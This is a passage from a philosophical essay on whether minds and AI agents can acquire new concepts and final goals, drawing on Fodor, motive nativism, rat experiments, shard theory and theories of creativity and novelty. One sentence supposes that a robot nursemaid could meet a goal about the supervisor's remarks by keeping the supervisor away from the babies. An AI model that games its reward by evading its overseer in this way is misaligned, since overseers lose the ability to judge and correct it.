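Their answer to the 2008 argument is that having a concept is a matter of degree. Let T(*c*) be the total information needed to specify a concept *c*, in bits, and let R(*c*) be the information the learner still has to get from outside in order to pick it out. Then:

degree of possession of *c* = T(*c*) − R(*c*)

In the flurg experiment, there are 16 equally likely candidates, so specifying one takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and T is 4. Before the first card, R is also 4 and the learner has 0 bits of the concept. After three cards, two candidates remain, R is 1, and the learner has 3 bits. After the fourth card, R is 0 and the learner has all 4. On this measure, a change in the learner's beliefs is also a change in how much of the concept the learner has, whereas Fodor would say that the beliefs changed and the concept was there throughout.

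Rule and Piantadosi use word processors as an example. All have a keyboard, so all can produce any text, including *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits of information. On an ordinary word processor, the user has to supply nearly all of those bits. Another has a button that inserts the whole book, so the user supplies almost nothing. A third has 19 unlabelled buttons, one for each chapter, and the user has to press them in the right order, which takes log₂ 19! ≈ 57 bits.

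If the program instead has a button for each of the book's roughly 4,850 sentences, specifying their order takes about 52,400 bits, so the program already contains about 91% of the information. (Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits and 94%, but they appear to have used natural logarithms for this case and base 2 for the chapters.) The four programs can express the same things, yet it would be strange to say that the ordinary word processor contains *The Hobbit* just because someone could type it in.

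The measure is negative when R is greater than T. This may happen with relativity, if a person's existing ideas about space and time make it hard enough to learn. R is infinite if a learning mechanism can never produce the concept, as the bunting's star-learning mechanism could presumably never produce CARBURETTOR.

Nobody knows how to calculate T for a real concept, and its value depends on the language used to describe the concept. In theory, changing the language alters T by no more than a fixed amount, but for a simple concept that amount could be larger than T itself. The measure is more useful for making an argument than for measuring concepts. It makes the claim that babies have CARBURETTOR look as implausible as the claim that a blank document contains *The Hobbit*. But it doesn't show that learning can extend what a mind can express in principle, and Rule and Piantadosi don't think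 learning can do this.

### From concepts to goals

Rule and Piantadosi include goals, beliefs and emotions among the computations that a mind can express. Fodor's second premise applies unchanged to goals, because an agent cannot hypothesise a goal it cannot describe.

Suppose a supervisor awards the robot nursemaid a point whenever no baby is lonely but doesn't explain why. To work out what the supervisor wants, the nursemaid can test "every baby is charged", "no area is overcrowded", and any combination of such conditions. It might do fairly well with "every baby has another baby nearby". But no combination of its primitives picks out the lonely babies, so it can't test the right hypothesis, however many points it receives.

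The 2008 argument would imply that an agent already has every goal it can describe, including those it will never generate. Fodor's 1981 distinction between what is available as a hypothesis and what is available for general use is more helpful, because it resembles the one between the expressible range and the reachable range.

Fodor's first premise doesn't apply to goal languages, because they can change without hypothesis testing. An engineer can install a sensor for loneliness, the robotic equivalent of Fodor's pill. Training can also change the language gradually in response to experience. When Péré and colleagues' robot learned a code for the ball's position, its encoder had only one group of settings at a time, and training adjusted them to reduce an error. The robot did not represent other possible codes and choose between them.

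A nativist could repeat the objection about fixed learning rules and count every possible setting of the encoder as a hypothesis. Carey's point about the buntings also applies to the encoder. An observer can list all the star patterns a nestling could learn, even though the nestling has no such list.

An agent could also acquire a new concept through words. Suppose the supervisor tells the nursemaid "baby 4 is lonely" and later "baby 4 is no longer lonely". At first, the nursemaid knows only that the word applies to some babies and not to others. It could already have the goal that nobody calls baby 4 lonely, though it might achieve this by keeping the supervisor away. If it then invents a predicate for a hidden condition and connects the word with that predicate, "lonely" could come to describe the babies and not just the supervisor's remarks. A child gives meaning to "seven" in a similar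 way, and the nursemaid doesn't need a definition of loneliness before it starts.

Final goals also differ from concepts in how they can be tested. The experimenter's answers can confirm a hypothesis about flurgs, but it is unclear what could confirm the hypothesis that symmetry is worth pursuing for its own sake. If the test is whether symmetry earns a reward, the agent may only have discovered a means to the reward. An agent can also acquire a goal without forming any hypothesis about it, as the CoinRun agent seems to have done when training left it running to the right. Fodor's argument therefore limits which goals an agent can consider and test, but not which goals training, teaching or an accident might give it.

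## Whether humans acquire new final goals

Even if Fodor was right that nobody learns a basic concept, people might still acquire new final goals by coming to care about things they could already describe. Motive nativism therefore needs a separate argument. The strong version holds that people's basic final goals are innate. A weaker version holds only that the mechanisms that determine people's final goals are innate, which leaves room for goals that none of their ancestors had.

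### Why observation cannot supply values

The evolutionary psychologists Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, build their case on David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The senses report what things are like and how they are related. They do not report how much an outcome is worth to the organism.
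2. A learning procedure that treats every subject alike, such as logic or pattern detection, has only the senses' reports to work on.
3. Such a procedure therefore cannot arrive at a value.
4. Animals and people do value things, and they do it well enough to survive. Something in their built-in design must supply the values.
5. An organism cannot value something without picking it out. Motivational systems therefore need innate concepts as well as innate values.

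To support the first step, they point out that the same infant is something to care for, something to eat, a home or an obstacle, depending on which organism encounters it. The infant's appearance doesn't determine which response is right.

The first four steps are hard to dispute. Rolf and Asada similarly argued that, for robots, the statistics of perception cannot determine what is worth wanting. But a single built-in reward would be enough to satisfy these steps. To show that people have many innate values, Tooby and colleagues imagine someone who chooses food for its kindness and friends for their flavour and calories. They infer that two areas of life have separate innate standards if no single standard could produce good choices in both. They don't posit a separate drive to walk, because walking serves other goals. They think the real debate is about the size of the "irreducible core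 set" of innate values.

The fifth step is weaker than it looks. To make an animal keep away from snakes, they say, evolution must give it a way to tag things as snakes, a measure of their distance, and a rule that makes greater distance better. They call the tagging a skeletal concept of a snake. For sexual attraction, they suggest that one cue reliably separating males from females might be enough to begin with, and that a richer concept could grow around it. An innate detector this simple has little in common with a zoologist's concept of a snake, which can enter into any number of thoughts. It is closer to the distance check that triggers a goal in the nanny without giving it a general idea of danger.

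Tooby and colleagues also propose a test for whether children get their values from other people. If a motive develops even though everyone around the child discourages it, the child can't have copied it. For example, children refuse food that their parents urge on them, and people pursue many goals that others punish them for. But the test doesn't rule out learning from the child's own experience, since a child who gets into trouble for taking biscuits may have learned to want them by eating them. Children's fears are better evidence, because children in American cities often fear snakes, spiders and the dark but rarely cars or stoves, which are much more likely to hurt them.

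The argument is about where valuing has to start, and it leaves open whether people can later come to value other things for their own sake. Tooby and colleagues say that experience greatly expands what people value, partly by passing value back from a goal to the steps that lead to it.

### Fourteen built-in systems

Del Giudice's *A general motivational architecture for human and animal personality* tentatively lists what the core set might contain for humans. Leaving aside bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, the list has fourteen systems: aggression, fear, precaution, disgust, status, affiliation, reciprocity, mating, pair bonding, attachment, caregiving, acquisition, curiosity and play. It provisionally adds predation and creation.

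Each system monitors one kind of problem and triggers emotions. An infant's attachment system, for instance, has the goal of keeping a caregiver close or at least available. Separation causes distress, and the caregiver's return brings comfort. If crying doesn't bring the caregiver back, the infant may become angry and eventually despair.

A separate, open-ended system manages practical goals. When somebody touches something disgusting, disgust supplies the abstract goal of getting clean, and the practical system turns it into the goal of washing their hands. The biological goal of keeping out germs and toxins may not be represented anywhere in the person's brain. The practical system can also take on goals from plans and other people's orders, and it can pursue a goal for decades, such as becoming a surgeon.

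In Del Giudice's architecture, only the built-in systems supply ultimate value, so a goal such as becoming a surgeon is always a means. Del Giudice adds that such goals need not seem secondary to the person who has them. A surgeon could therefore sincerely report loving surgery for its own sake, and the goal would still count as instrumental. This is a consequence of how the architecture is set up rather than a finding about surgeons. To test it, researchers would need to find out whether people keep pursuing such a goal once it no longer serves any built-in system.

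### Means that become ends

The American psychologist Gordon Allport thought that people routinely acquire new final goals. In 1937, he called the process by which a means becomes an end *functional autonomy*. A former sailor longs for the sea, though he may first have gone there to earn a living. A miser keeps saving money he has no plan to spend, and a good craftsman works carefully even when neither pay nor praise depends on it. Allport compared an adult's motives to a tree, which grew from a seed but no longer gets its nourishment from it.

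These examples show that a motive can outlast the reason it began, but not that it has become independent of every innate motive. Going to sea also gave the sailor company, excitement and pride in his skill. He may still long for the sea because of those rewards, even though another has gone.

A nativist who gives this reply should be able to explain how the remaining motives work. In *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, Murayama and Jach (2025) argue that psychologists often can't do this. Their main example is the "need for competence", which psychologists use to explain why people explore, practise and seek positive feedback. Saying that people explore because they need to master their surroundings names a cause but doesn't explain how it works, which Murayama and Jach call the black-box problem. They propose that such motives are patterns that emerge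 from simpler mental computations, and that people then notice and name these patterns.

A machine might find new information rewarding and notice further gaps in its knowledge whenever it learned something. It would then explore, stick at puzzles and check its results. No part of the machine would represent competence or aim at it, but an observer might well say that the machine needed to feel competent.

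If many human motives are like this, some entries on Del Giudice's list may be summaries of behaviour rather than separate mechanisms. A new high-level motive could also appear without a new basic drive, simply from applying the same computations to new material. This would count against the strong version of motive nativism but not the weaker one, since the machine still depends on a built-in reward for information.

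### What rats have to learn about food

Hunger seems a good candidate for a motive that needs no learning. Starting in the 1990s, Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson tested whether it directly makes rats work harder for food.

*Animal emotion* describes one of Balleine's experiments from 1992. Rats that were not hungry learned to press a lever for an unfamiliar food, either protein pellets or a starchy solution. Balleine then made some of them hungry and measured how often they pressed when the lever no longer delivered food, so they could rely only on what they already knew about it. The hungry rats pressed more than the others only if they had previously eaten the food while hungry.

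*The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* reports a similar result for thirst. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for a sugar solution. When the researchers made the rats thirsty instead of hungry, the rats worked harder for the solution only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. Likewise, rats that learned to press a lever for food while hungry didn't immediately press less once they were full. They pressed less only after eating the food while full.

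Balleine and Dickinson call this *incentive learning*. It is as if the rat kept a table of values V(*o*, *m*), with one entry for each food or drink *o* in each bodily state *m*, such as hunger. The rat fills in the entry for pellets and hunger by eating pellets while hungry. Until then, hunger makes no difference to how hard it works for them.

Rats therefore aren't born with the goal of getting whatever food would relieve their hunger. But they enjoy eating when hungry without having to learn to, and that enjoyment supplies the value that goes into the table. The experiments fit the weaker version of motive nativism well, because a built-in mechanism gives value to particular foods that evolution could not have specified.

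*Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* reports the same kind of learning in mice, though in small groups of 5 and 11 animals. How often animals need this learning is less certain. Balleine and Dickinson found that rats that had become ill after drinking sugar solution kept working for it until they tasted it again, but Robert Rescorla's later results cast doubt on whether the second taste was necessary.

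*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge that seems to point the other way. Rats learned that when a stick popped out, a spray of unpleasantly salty water would follow. The researchers then injected them with chemicals that produce a severe craving for salt. When the stick next appeared, with no spray, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, even though they had never tasted salt while craving it.

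The two results may concern different kinds of behaviour. The salt-craving rats approached a signal, whereas Balleine's rats performed an action to get something. *The positive valence system* says that only the first kind of response is directly sensitive to a change in bodily need. If so, the salt experiment is better evidence for nativism than the lever experiments, because an innate system made the rats want something they had only ever disliked.

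### When the reward stops

None of these experiments created a goal independent of the original reward. In Balleine's tests the lever delivered nothing, but the rats could not know that at first, and the tests were short. To find out whether a means has become an end, researchers have to make the original reward worthless and see what the animal still does.

*Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (Iguchi, 2017) reports an experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for food and then had an hour to eat as much of that food as they liked. In the middle stage of training, they then pressed less in a three-minute test without rewards than they did after an hour of eating ordinary chow. They did not press less at the beginning of training or after long practice.

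Psychologists usually explain the persistence of the rats that kept pressing after long practice as habit, though these rats look a little like Allport's miser. The sight of the lever triggers pressing, whether or not the rat wants what the lever produces. A habit isn't a final goal. If a rat valued having the lever down, it should learn another way to lower it when its paw could no longer reach.

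A simple model of reward learning makes the difference between a means and an end more precise. Suppose a learner uses keys to open chests. Let V(key) be the value it gives to having a key, *r* the reward it gets from the chest, and α the rate at which it learns. After each chest:

V(key) ← V(key) + α(*r* − V(key))

If every chest gives a reward of 1, V(key) rises towards 1 and the learner will work to get keys. If the chests are then empty, *r* is 0 and, with α = 0.1, V(key) loses a tenth of its value with each chest, falling to about 0.12 after 20. The learner valued keys only because they predicted reward. (The game-playing agent that collected useless keys was no longer learning when it was tested, so its behaviour could not fade in this way.) Keys would become a final goal only if having one contributed to *r* itself.

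The philosopher Timothy Schroeder makes nearly the same distinction in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), which argues that to desire something intrinsically is to represent it in a way that makes it count as a reward for the brain's learning system. On this view, people can acquire an intrinsic desire when that system starts to treat something new as a reward, perhaps because the new thing has long accompanied other rewards. They can't acquire one just by concluding that something would be good to want.

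Schroeder's theory is clear about what would have to change, but it is hard to tell whether the change has happened. Dopamine cells, which are central to the reward system, respond to signals that predict a reward as well as to rewards. A brain recording of a miser looking at money might therefore look the same whether the miser valued money as an end or as a means. A more informative test would be whether the miser could still learn new behaviour with money as the reward, long after money had stopped bringing anything else. *On the origin of the reward function* (2025) considers how rewards arise, including through association and learning from other people, alongside innate rewards such as meat for carnivores.

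### What the genome can specify

Genes have to connect innate rewards to the right things. A gene can help build a sweetness detector on the tongue, but it is harder to see how one could make somebody value friendship or fear death. The AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Steven Byrnes have both written about this problem, hoping to learn how to give an AI good values.

Turner (2022) argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* that genes cannot directly specify most human values. People learn concepts such as death during their lives, and the brain cells that encode a given concept probably differ from person to person. The genome is fixed before any of this happens, so it can't contain instructions to connect those particular cells to fear. Similarly, before a neural network is trained, an engineer can't write code that will find the concept of a tree inside it.

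Turner's list of things the genome cannot detect includes thoughts about one's family, thoughts about cheating on a partner, and the belief that someone else has higher status. Several of Del Giudice's systems seem to need this kind of information. Turner does accept that genes could build a detector for cute faces, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable places.

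Concepts may end up in predictable places in the brain, at least relative to one another. Turner replies that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently. If caring about others depended on a circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person, people born blind should lack that concern, but they do care about others.

In the discussion of Turner's essay, one commenter suggests that genes might identify a concept by examples. An innate circuit could store a few rough images of trees and, once the brain had developed, find the cells that responded to them most strongly. Turner agrees that this is possible in theory but thinks it is very unlikely to explain much. Turner first put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events of this kind at 4%, then raised it to 8% and later lowered it to 3%.

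Turner and Quintin Pope offer an alternative called *shard theory*, in which people build up values from experiences of reward. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was then a researcher, illustrates the theory with friendship in its summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). When someone tells a joke and a friend smiles, the joke-teller's brain treats the smile as a reward. Learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to spend time with the friend. After many such events, the person has a lasting tendency to favour the friendship in similar situations. Like Allport, Pope and Turner also expect some means to become values in their own right.

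Byrnes agrees that genes can't simply connect innate reactions to learned concepts. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* describes an acquaintance whose remark about politics implies that the listener is stupid. Everything the listener needs to understand the insult is learned, but Byrnes thinks it hurts because of an innate drive to feel liked and admired. Byrnes would be more pleased to learn of secret admiration from Tom Hanks than from an obscure official who could do more to help. So the drive can't just be a learned strategy for getting help, though the pleasure of being admired by a film star might also be learned.

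According to Byrnes, the hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate "steering" circuits, which guide learning in the rest of the brain. Imprinting in geese shows how such a circuit could come to respond to something that no gene describes:

1. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a crude innate detector responds to anything roughly like a mother. A boot or a box will do.
2. While it responds, it trains a second circuit to recognise whatever the gosling is looking at.
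3. The training then stops for good. The second circuit sends its output along a route that was there from the start, and innate circuits use it to make being near that object rewarding.

If this is right, the gosling acquires a final goal about one particular goose or box. In the terms used for the nursemaid, it has an innate template, "be near ___", and experience fills the gap, so the goal is a new instance of an existing class.

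Many human social motives would need something more flexible. Byrnes suggests that when people think about someone else's feelings, they briefly and involuntarily feel a faint version of them. Innate circuits could respond to this faint feeling without interpreting the thought that produced it. For example, a very simple circuit for envy might give a negative reward whenever an unhappy person faintly feels someone else's happiness. Byrnes presents these mechanisms as sketches, and argues for the faint feelings partly on the grounds that no other explanation comes to mind.

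Turner and Byrnes both think that people learn their concepts and most of their particular desires, and that innate rewards and reactions guide this learning. Pope rejects the idea that the mind starts as a blank slate. Turner and Byrnes differ mainly in emphasis. Turner stresses how much learning can build from simple rewards, while Byrnes thinks that the innate circuits are intricate and include specific social drives. Byrnes has guessed that it would take thousands of lines of code to describe the innate rewards, and millions or billions to describe everything an adult wants.

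Twin studies don't easily settle how much of what people value is innate. *The heritability of human values* (2022) criticises shard theory for neglecting evidence that genes influence people's values, and that the genetic influence on behavioural traits tends to increase with age. But Byrnes expects that increase, because people who differ in what they find rewarding may take years to find the ideas and ways of life that suit them. Genes could therefore make a political outlook heritable without encoding anything about politics.

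### Trying to value something new

In all these accounts, people acquire new values without trying to. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard considers people who do try, such as a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. The music still bores her, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to stay awake.

Her position raises much the same puzzle as Fodor's account of concept learning. If she already values the music, she has nothing to acquire, and if she doesn't, it is hard to see what reason she has to work at it. Callard answers that people can grasp a value partially and know that their grasp is inadequate. The student acts on what Callard calls a *proleptic* reason. It is based on something she cares about now, such as her teacher's approval, but it also stands in for a better reason she expects to understand later.

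A nativist could say that the student acts on an old motive throughout, such as admiration for her teacher or curiosity about what other people hear in the music, and takes the class to satisfy it. This explains why she enrols but not what she is trying to achieve. If she only wanted approval, she could pretend to enjoy the music, but she would consider that a failure. Her goal resembles the counting words that a child memorises before understanding them, because she plans around it before she knows what it consists of.

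Callard's account makes sense of the student's effort, but it doesn't explain how the effort succeeds. Many people attend concerts for years and stay bored. If the student does come to love the music, what she finds rewarding must change, and she can't change that just by deciding to. Callard and Schroeder may therefore be describing different parts of the same process, in which a person can choose the experiences, but a learning system they don't directly control determines what they come to want.

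### Chess, mathematics and a religious vocation

No gene could have been selected for its effect on chess. A player who wants to checkmate an opponent has a goal descriptor that uses concepts from the rules of the game, and the innate detectors that Tooby and colleagues describe include nothing like it. But it is less clear that the player has a new source of value. Chess offers play, rivalry and rank, which are all on Del Giudice's list, and Tooby and colleagues count a preference for mastery over incompetence among people's innate values. Most players' love of chess probably comes from one or more old motives directed at a new object.

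Mathematicians often look for a more elegant proof of a theorem they already fully understand. Tooby and colleagues also think that people innately prefer understanding to confusion, but this general preference doesn't determine which of two clear proofs is better. Mathematicians learn to tell the difference over years of training, and some then pursue elegance for its own sake. This is a better candidate for a new class of final goal than the wish to solve a problem, because the standard of success is itself learned. A nativist might answer that elegance pleases people because it makes ideas easier to grasp, and that mathematicians have only become more sensitive to a pleasure they already had.

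A religious vocation is harder to explain as an old motive. A nun gives up sex, children, property and often any prospect of rank. The nativist can still point to affiliation with her community, to caregiving if she looks after the sick, and to attachment if she relates to God as a child does to a parent. If attachment were the motive, we would expect her to need some feeling of closeness to God to keep to her vocation. But Mother Teresa's letters, published after her death, describe decades in which she felt that God was absent, and she stayed a nun throughout.

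Her case doesn't refute motive nativism, because she still had her community, her work with the poor and, eventually, worldwide admiration. But it shows how hard the view is to test. Fourteen built-in systems can combine in 2¹⁴ − 1 = 16,383 ways, so a nativist can nearly always find a combination that fits a life after the fact. For a fair test, the nativist would have to say beforehand which systems sustain a particular vocation, and predict that people will abandon it when it no longer satisfies those systems.

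## Whether the dispute is only about words

Two people can agree on every fact about an agent and still disagree about whether it has acquired a new class of goals. Péré and colleagues trained a robot arm on pictures of a ball. Its encoder turns an image into a few numbers both before and after training, and training changes only the encoder's weights. One person might describe each of the robot's goals as a short list of numbers. The robot could always have produced any such list, so on this description it has gained new instances at most. Another person might describe the goals by what the numbers stand for, and say that the robot can now aim for positions of the ball, which is a new class of goal. Both people would predict the same movements from the arm, so no experiment on it would settle their argument.

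The same thing can happen with any digital machine. At a low enough level, a goal descriptor is a pattern of bits. If a machine reserves 1,000 bits for its current goal, it has 2^1,000 possible patterns from the start, and learning never adds one. At a higher level, new classes are easy to produce. Even the nursemaid gains one with each new baby if we sort its goals by which baby they concern. On the deflationary view, the whole dispute is only about which description to choose. Researchers who study creativity and artificial life have met the same problem, and some have tried to define novelty formally.

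### Exploring a space and changing it

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden described creativity as movement through a "conceptual space", the possibilities that a set of rules allows. *Exploratory* creativity finds something new within the space, as when a composer writes another fugue in an established style. *Transformational* creativity changes the rules. One of Boden's examples is August Kekulé's discovery that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring. Chemists had considered only chains, and exploring the possible chains would never have led to a ring. Applied to goals, producing a new instance is exploration, and generator extension is transformation.

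Boden did not explain exactly how the rules define a space, which leaves the difference between exploring and transforming unclear. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, starts from a universe *U* of all possible concepts and separates three sets of rules:

- *R* determines which members of *U* belong to the conceptual space *C*.
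- *T* is a particular creator's technique for getting from some concepts to others.
- *E* determines how valuable a concept is.

An expert organist and a struggling student may both accept the rules of Bach's harmony, so they share *R* but differ greatly in *T*. If the concepts are goal descriptors, *R* corresponds to the goal language, *C* to the expressible range, and *T* to the goal generators.

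Suppose an agent produces a goal *c* for the first time. Perhaps *c* was already in *C* and within reach of *T*, and the agent found it by luck. Perhaps *c* was in *C* but out of reach until *T* changed. Or perhaps *c* was outside *C* until *R* changed, which is what Boden meant by transformation. But the change in *R* may have added only *c*, and a goal found by luck may be much more valuable. Wiggins remarks that outsiders often can't tell these events apart, and concludes that Boden's boundary is ill-defined.

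Wiggins then makes the boundary more precise in a way that helps the deflationary view. *R* and *T* are themselves expressions in some language *L*. If a program has a technique for getting from one set of rules to another and a standard for judging them, it can search *L* for better rules just as it searches *U* for concepts. The two searches have the same structure, so transforming a space is also a form of exploration, in which the program searches a space of spaces.

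For example, if *U* contains three goals, *a*, *b* and *c*, any subset of them can be a space, so there are 2³ = 8 spaces. (Wiggins also puts an "empty concept" in every space, which doesn't affect the count.) An agent whose rules allow only *a* and *b* can explore forever without finding *c*. If it adopts rules that allow all three, it has transformed its space, but it is also correct to say that it has just moved from one of the eight spaces to another. Sigaud and colleagues build the same feature into their second-order problems, which draw goal spaces from a set of all possible goal spaces. This is another form of the regress objection to learned goal languages, and Wiggins leaves open what would happen at the next level up.

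Wiggins still thinks the distinction is worth keeping, because a community shares *R* and a change to it affects everyone, whereas a change to *T* affects one creator. Wiggins adds that a creator must be in some sense aware of its rules to transform them, and that otherwise the result is a happy accident. This condition does not suit goal languages well. The robot arm has no representation of its own encoder, yet after training it can set goals that it could not set before.

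Wiggins uses the term *aberration* for cases where a creator's technique produces a concept that breaks the rules in *R*. If the concept is valuable, the creator may revise *R* to admit it. If a goal generator did this, observers could say either that the agent had gone beyond its goal language or that they had misdescribed the language. The agent would also need some way to become motivated by the concept. *Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity* proposes one, in which a creator that finds something unexpected forms the intention to explore that part of the space.

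### Degrees of transformation

Ritchie (2012), in *A closer look at creativity as search*, points out that Wiggins's formalism never defines when one system is a transformation of another. Ritchie's definition requires that the search for rules can get from the old system to the new one, and that the two differ in how acceptable they rate at least one concept. Ritchie admits that a difference over a single concept would be enough. That difference need not even change which concepts belong to the space. Ratings run from 0 to 1, and Wiggins includes a concept if it scores at least 0.5, so raising one goal's rating from 0.2 to 0.3 would count as a transformation.

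A measure of degree might be more useful than a yes-or-no definition. *Transformational Creativity in Science* (Schapiro, Black and Varshney, 2025) represents a conceptual space as a network in which some rules depend on others, and measures a rule's transformative potential by counting the rules that depend on it. It proves that the rule with the highest count is always an axiom, meaning a rule that depends on no others. Any other rule depends on at least one axiom, and that axiom has a higher count because it includes the rule itself as well as everything that depends on the rule.

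However, the count depends on how someone draws the network. In one example from Schapiro and colleagues, the theorem that a triangle's angles add up to 180° depends on Euclid's parallel postulate. Given Euclid's other usual assumptions, mathematicians can instead take the theorem as the axiom and derive the postulate from it. The geometry would be the same, but a different rule would have the greatest transformative potential. Schapiro and colleagues also report a 2024 account by Santo, Wiggins and Cardoso, which defines transformation as a shift in the hypothesis space in response to new data. That account focuses on the cause of the change, which researchers can study without first agreeing on what counts as a new space.

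Language models have revived the argument. In *Universe of Thoughts* (2025), a model proposes a changed set of assumptions *R*′ for a problem, then looks for a solution under *R*′ that still meets the task's fixed requirements. This search is transformational relative to the original assumptions but exploratory relative to the model, because the same weights produce both *R*′ and the solution. *Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) considers it unresolved whether AI output is genuine conceptual transformation or combination on a huge scale, and suggests that Boden's scheme no longer fits AI. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) is stricter, and classes one supposedly transformational system as combinational because it recombines users' inputs by fixed rules. If fixed rules were enough to disqualify a system, no program could be transformational, since even a program that rewrites its rules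 follows other rules to do it.

### Novelty relative to a model

Artificial-life researchers try to build systems that keep producing new things, as biological evolution seems to. Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, argue that novelty makes no sense without a model of the system that is changing. They also use a *meta-model*, which supplies the concepts for building models, much as a map's key explains the symbols on the map. They define three kinds of novelty:

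- *Variation* fits the existing model, such as a finch's beak growing longer.
- *Innovation* requires a change to the model but not to the meta-model, such as a new species in an ecosystem.
- *Emergence* requires a change to the meta-model, such as single cells forming the first multicellular organism.

In the nursery, the model might list the nursemaid's five templates, and the meta-model might define a template as a predicate with a gap for a baby's name. The goal of rescuing baby 11 is then variation. A template for relieving loneliness is innovation, because it adds a predicate but fits that definition. A goal about the order of two events is emergence, because the meta-model includes no concept of order. But if the modeller had put the loneliness template in the original list, the first goal to relieve loneliness would be variation.

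Banzhaf and colleagues accept this consequence. In one of their examples, a model defines a variable as a whole number, so a change from 4 to 5 is variation and a change to 0.5 is innovation. If the modeller had allowed fractions, both changes would be variation. Likewise, the appearance of a species is not novel relative to a model that already includes it. They also say that every kind of novelty can ultimately be connected to variations at the lowest level, which is half of the deflationary case.

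Some later work defines novelty relative to an observer instead. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) counts something as new if the observer's current statistical model could not predict it, and *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) notes that somebody has to judge what is unexpected. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts such a definition but objects that it is subjective. The objection also applies to some extent to Banzhaf and colleagues. They can reply that anyone can check whether a change fits a model once it is written down, and that a useful model has to represent the system reasonably well. But this doesn't determine which of several good models to use.

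Banzhaf, Beslon and colleagues (2016), in *Open-Endedness*, use Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to their neighbours, as an example of a program with two good models. The programmer's model contains only cells and rules, and it never changes. An observer who notices a pattern travelling across the grid may call it a glider and add gliders to a second model, in which they are emergent. Banzhaf and colleagues still doubt that such a program can keep producing novelty, because its code can't use what the observer has noticed. To use it, the program would have to recognise gliders itself and write new code to exploit them, which they describe as an open research problem.

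Whether an agent's own machinery uses a category does not depend on how we describe the agent. HOLMES found pattern-emitting creatures in Lenia but could not aim for them, because only its human observers had that category. The robot arm, by contrast, uses its codes to choose goals and score its attempts.

A more recent statement of the theory, *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025), says that a model stays static if the language it is written in has no means of changing it. For example, calculus provides no way to add an equation to a set while someone is solving it. But an agent's goal language can change without containing the means to change itself, as when training changed the robot arm's codes from outside.

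### Banning the disputed words

William James described an argument about whether a man who walks round a tree also goes round a squirrel on the trunk, if the squirrel keeps the tree between them. He does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it. He doesn't if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, behind it, and on its other side. The argument ends once people distinguish the two meanings.

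The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means, and proposes a test:

1. Ban the suspect word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the parties still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. Roughly, settling that sentence either way should lead reasonable people to settle the original one.
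3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute has some substance. If not, it was verbal, unless the ban has removed the only words that could state the disagreement.

People who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer usually turn out to disagree about what the defendant did, whereas those who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may agree about everything else about it. Chalmers offers the test as a heuristic, because the parties have to judge whether the remaining disagreement is itself verbal, and they may need to ban more words. The result also applies only to those parties, since other people may use the same sentence to argue about something else.

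In this dispute, the words to ban are "new", "class" and "innate", along with obvious synonyms. Chalmers suggests replacing a banned word with numbered versions, one for each meaning. A concept could be innate₁ if the learner can define it from what it starts with, innate₂ if some possible experience would lead the learner to it, and innate₃ if it develops in nearly every environment where the learner survives. The concept CHECKMATE is innate₂ in people, because people acquire it, but it is plainly not innate₃. Georges Rey, a nativist, claims that children possess SEVEN from the start, which is a claim about innate₁.

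When the disputed word is set aside, Rey and Susan Carey still disagree about whether a young child's logical resources are enough to define "exactly seven". Carey's claim about expressive power depends on the answer, so this part of their dispute is substantive.

### Four questions that survive

The ban still allows us to ask whether somebody with only the agent's design could list every goal the agent could ever set. If the agent is digital and has limited memory, that person could in principle do so by running the learning rule on every possible sequence of inputs and recording the results. But there are 2^4,900 possible 70 × 70 images in pure black and white, a number with 1,476 digits, so nobody will ever finish the list.

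The word "could" is ambiguous, as "new" was. Ritchie defines two replacements: what a system can reach with unlimited search, and what it can reach in *m* steps. Nativists who appeal to a fixed learning rule mean something like unlimited search, while their opponents usually care about what can happen in a lifetime. Banzhaf and colleagues similarly call a finite system "effectively" open-ended if it still has ample room for novelty. For an agent that writes programs, a computer can list every goal by listing all programs in order of length. But if histories can be of any length, no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they score all histories alike, so even an unlimited list would not show which programs express the same goal.

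Researchers can test whether experience changes the goals an agent reaches in its lifetime by giving identical copies different histories and comparing the goals they set within *m* steps. Almost any agent will show some difference, including a nursemaid that meets an eleventh baby, and nativists can accept this. The result is more informative if it shows how large the difference is and whether it goes beyond names and numbers.

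Information theory can measure how much of an agent's goal language comes from its environment. Suppose an agent could develop in any of 1,024 equally likely environments, and specifying its final goal language takes 12 bits. If it ends up with a different language in each environment, the environment supplies log₂ 1,024 = 10 of those bits. If it ends up with one of only four languages, each in a quarter of the environments, the environment supplies 2. These figures depend on which environments we include and how we encode the language, as did the figures in the 2025 reply to Fodor that measured possession of a concept in bits.

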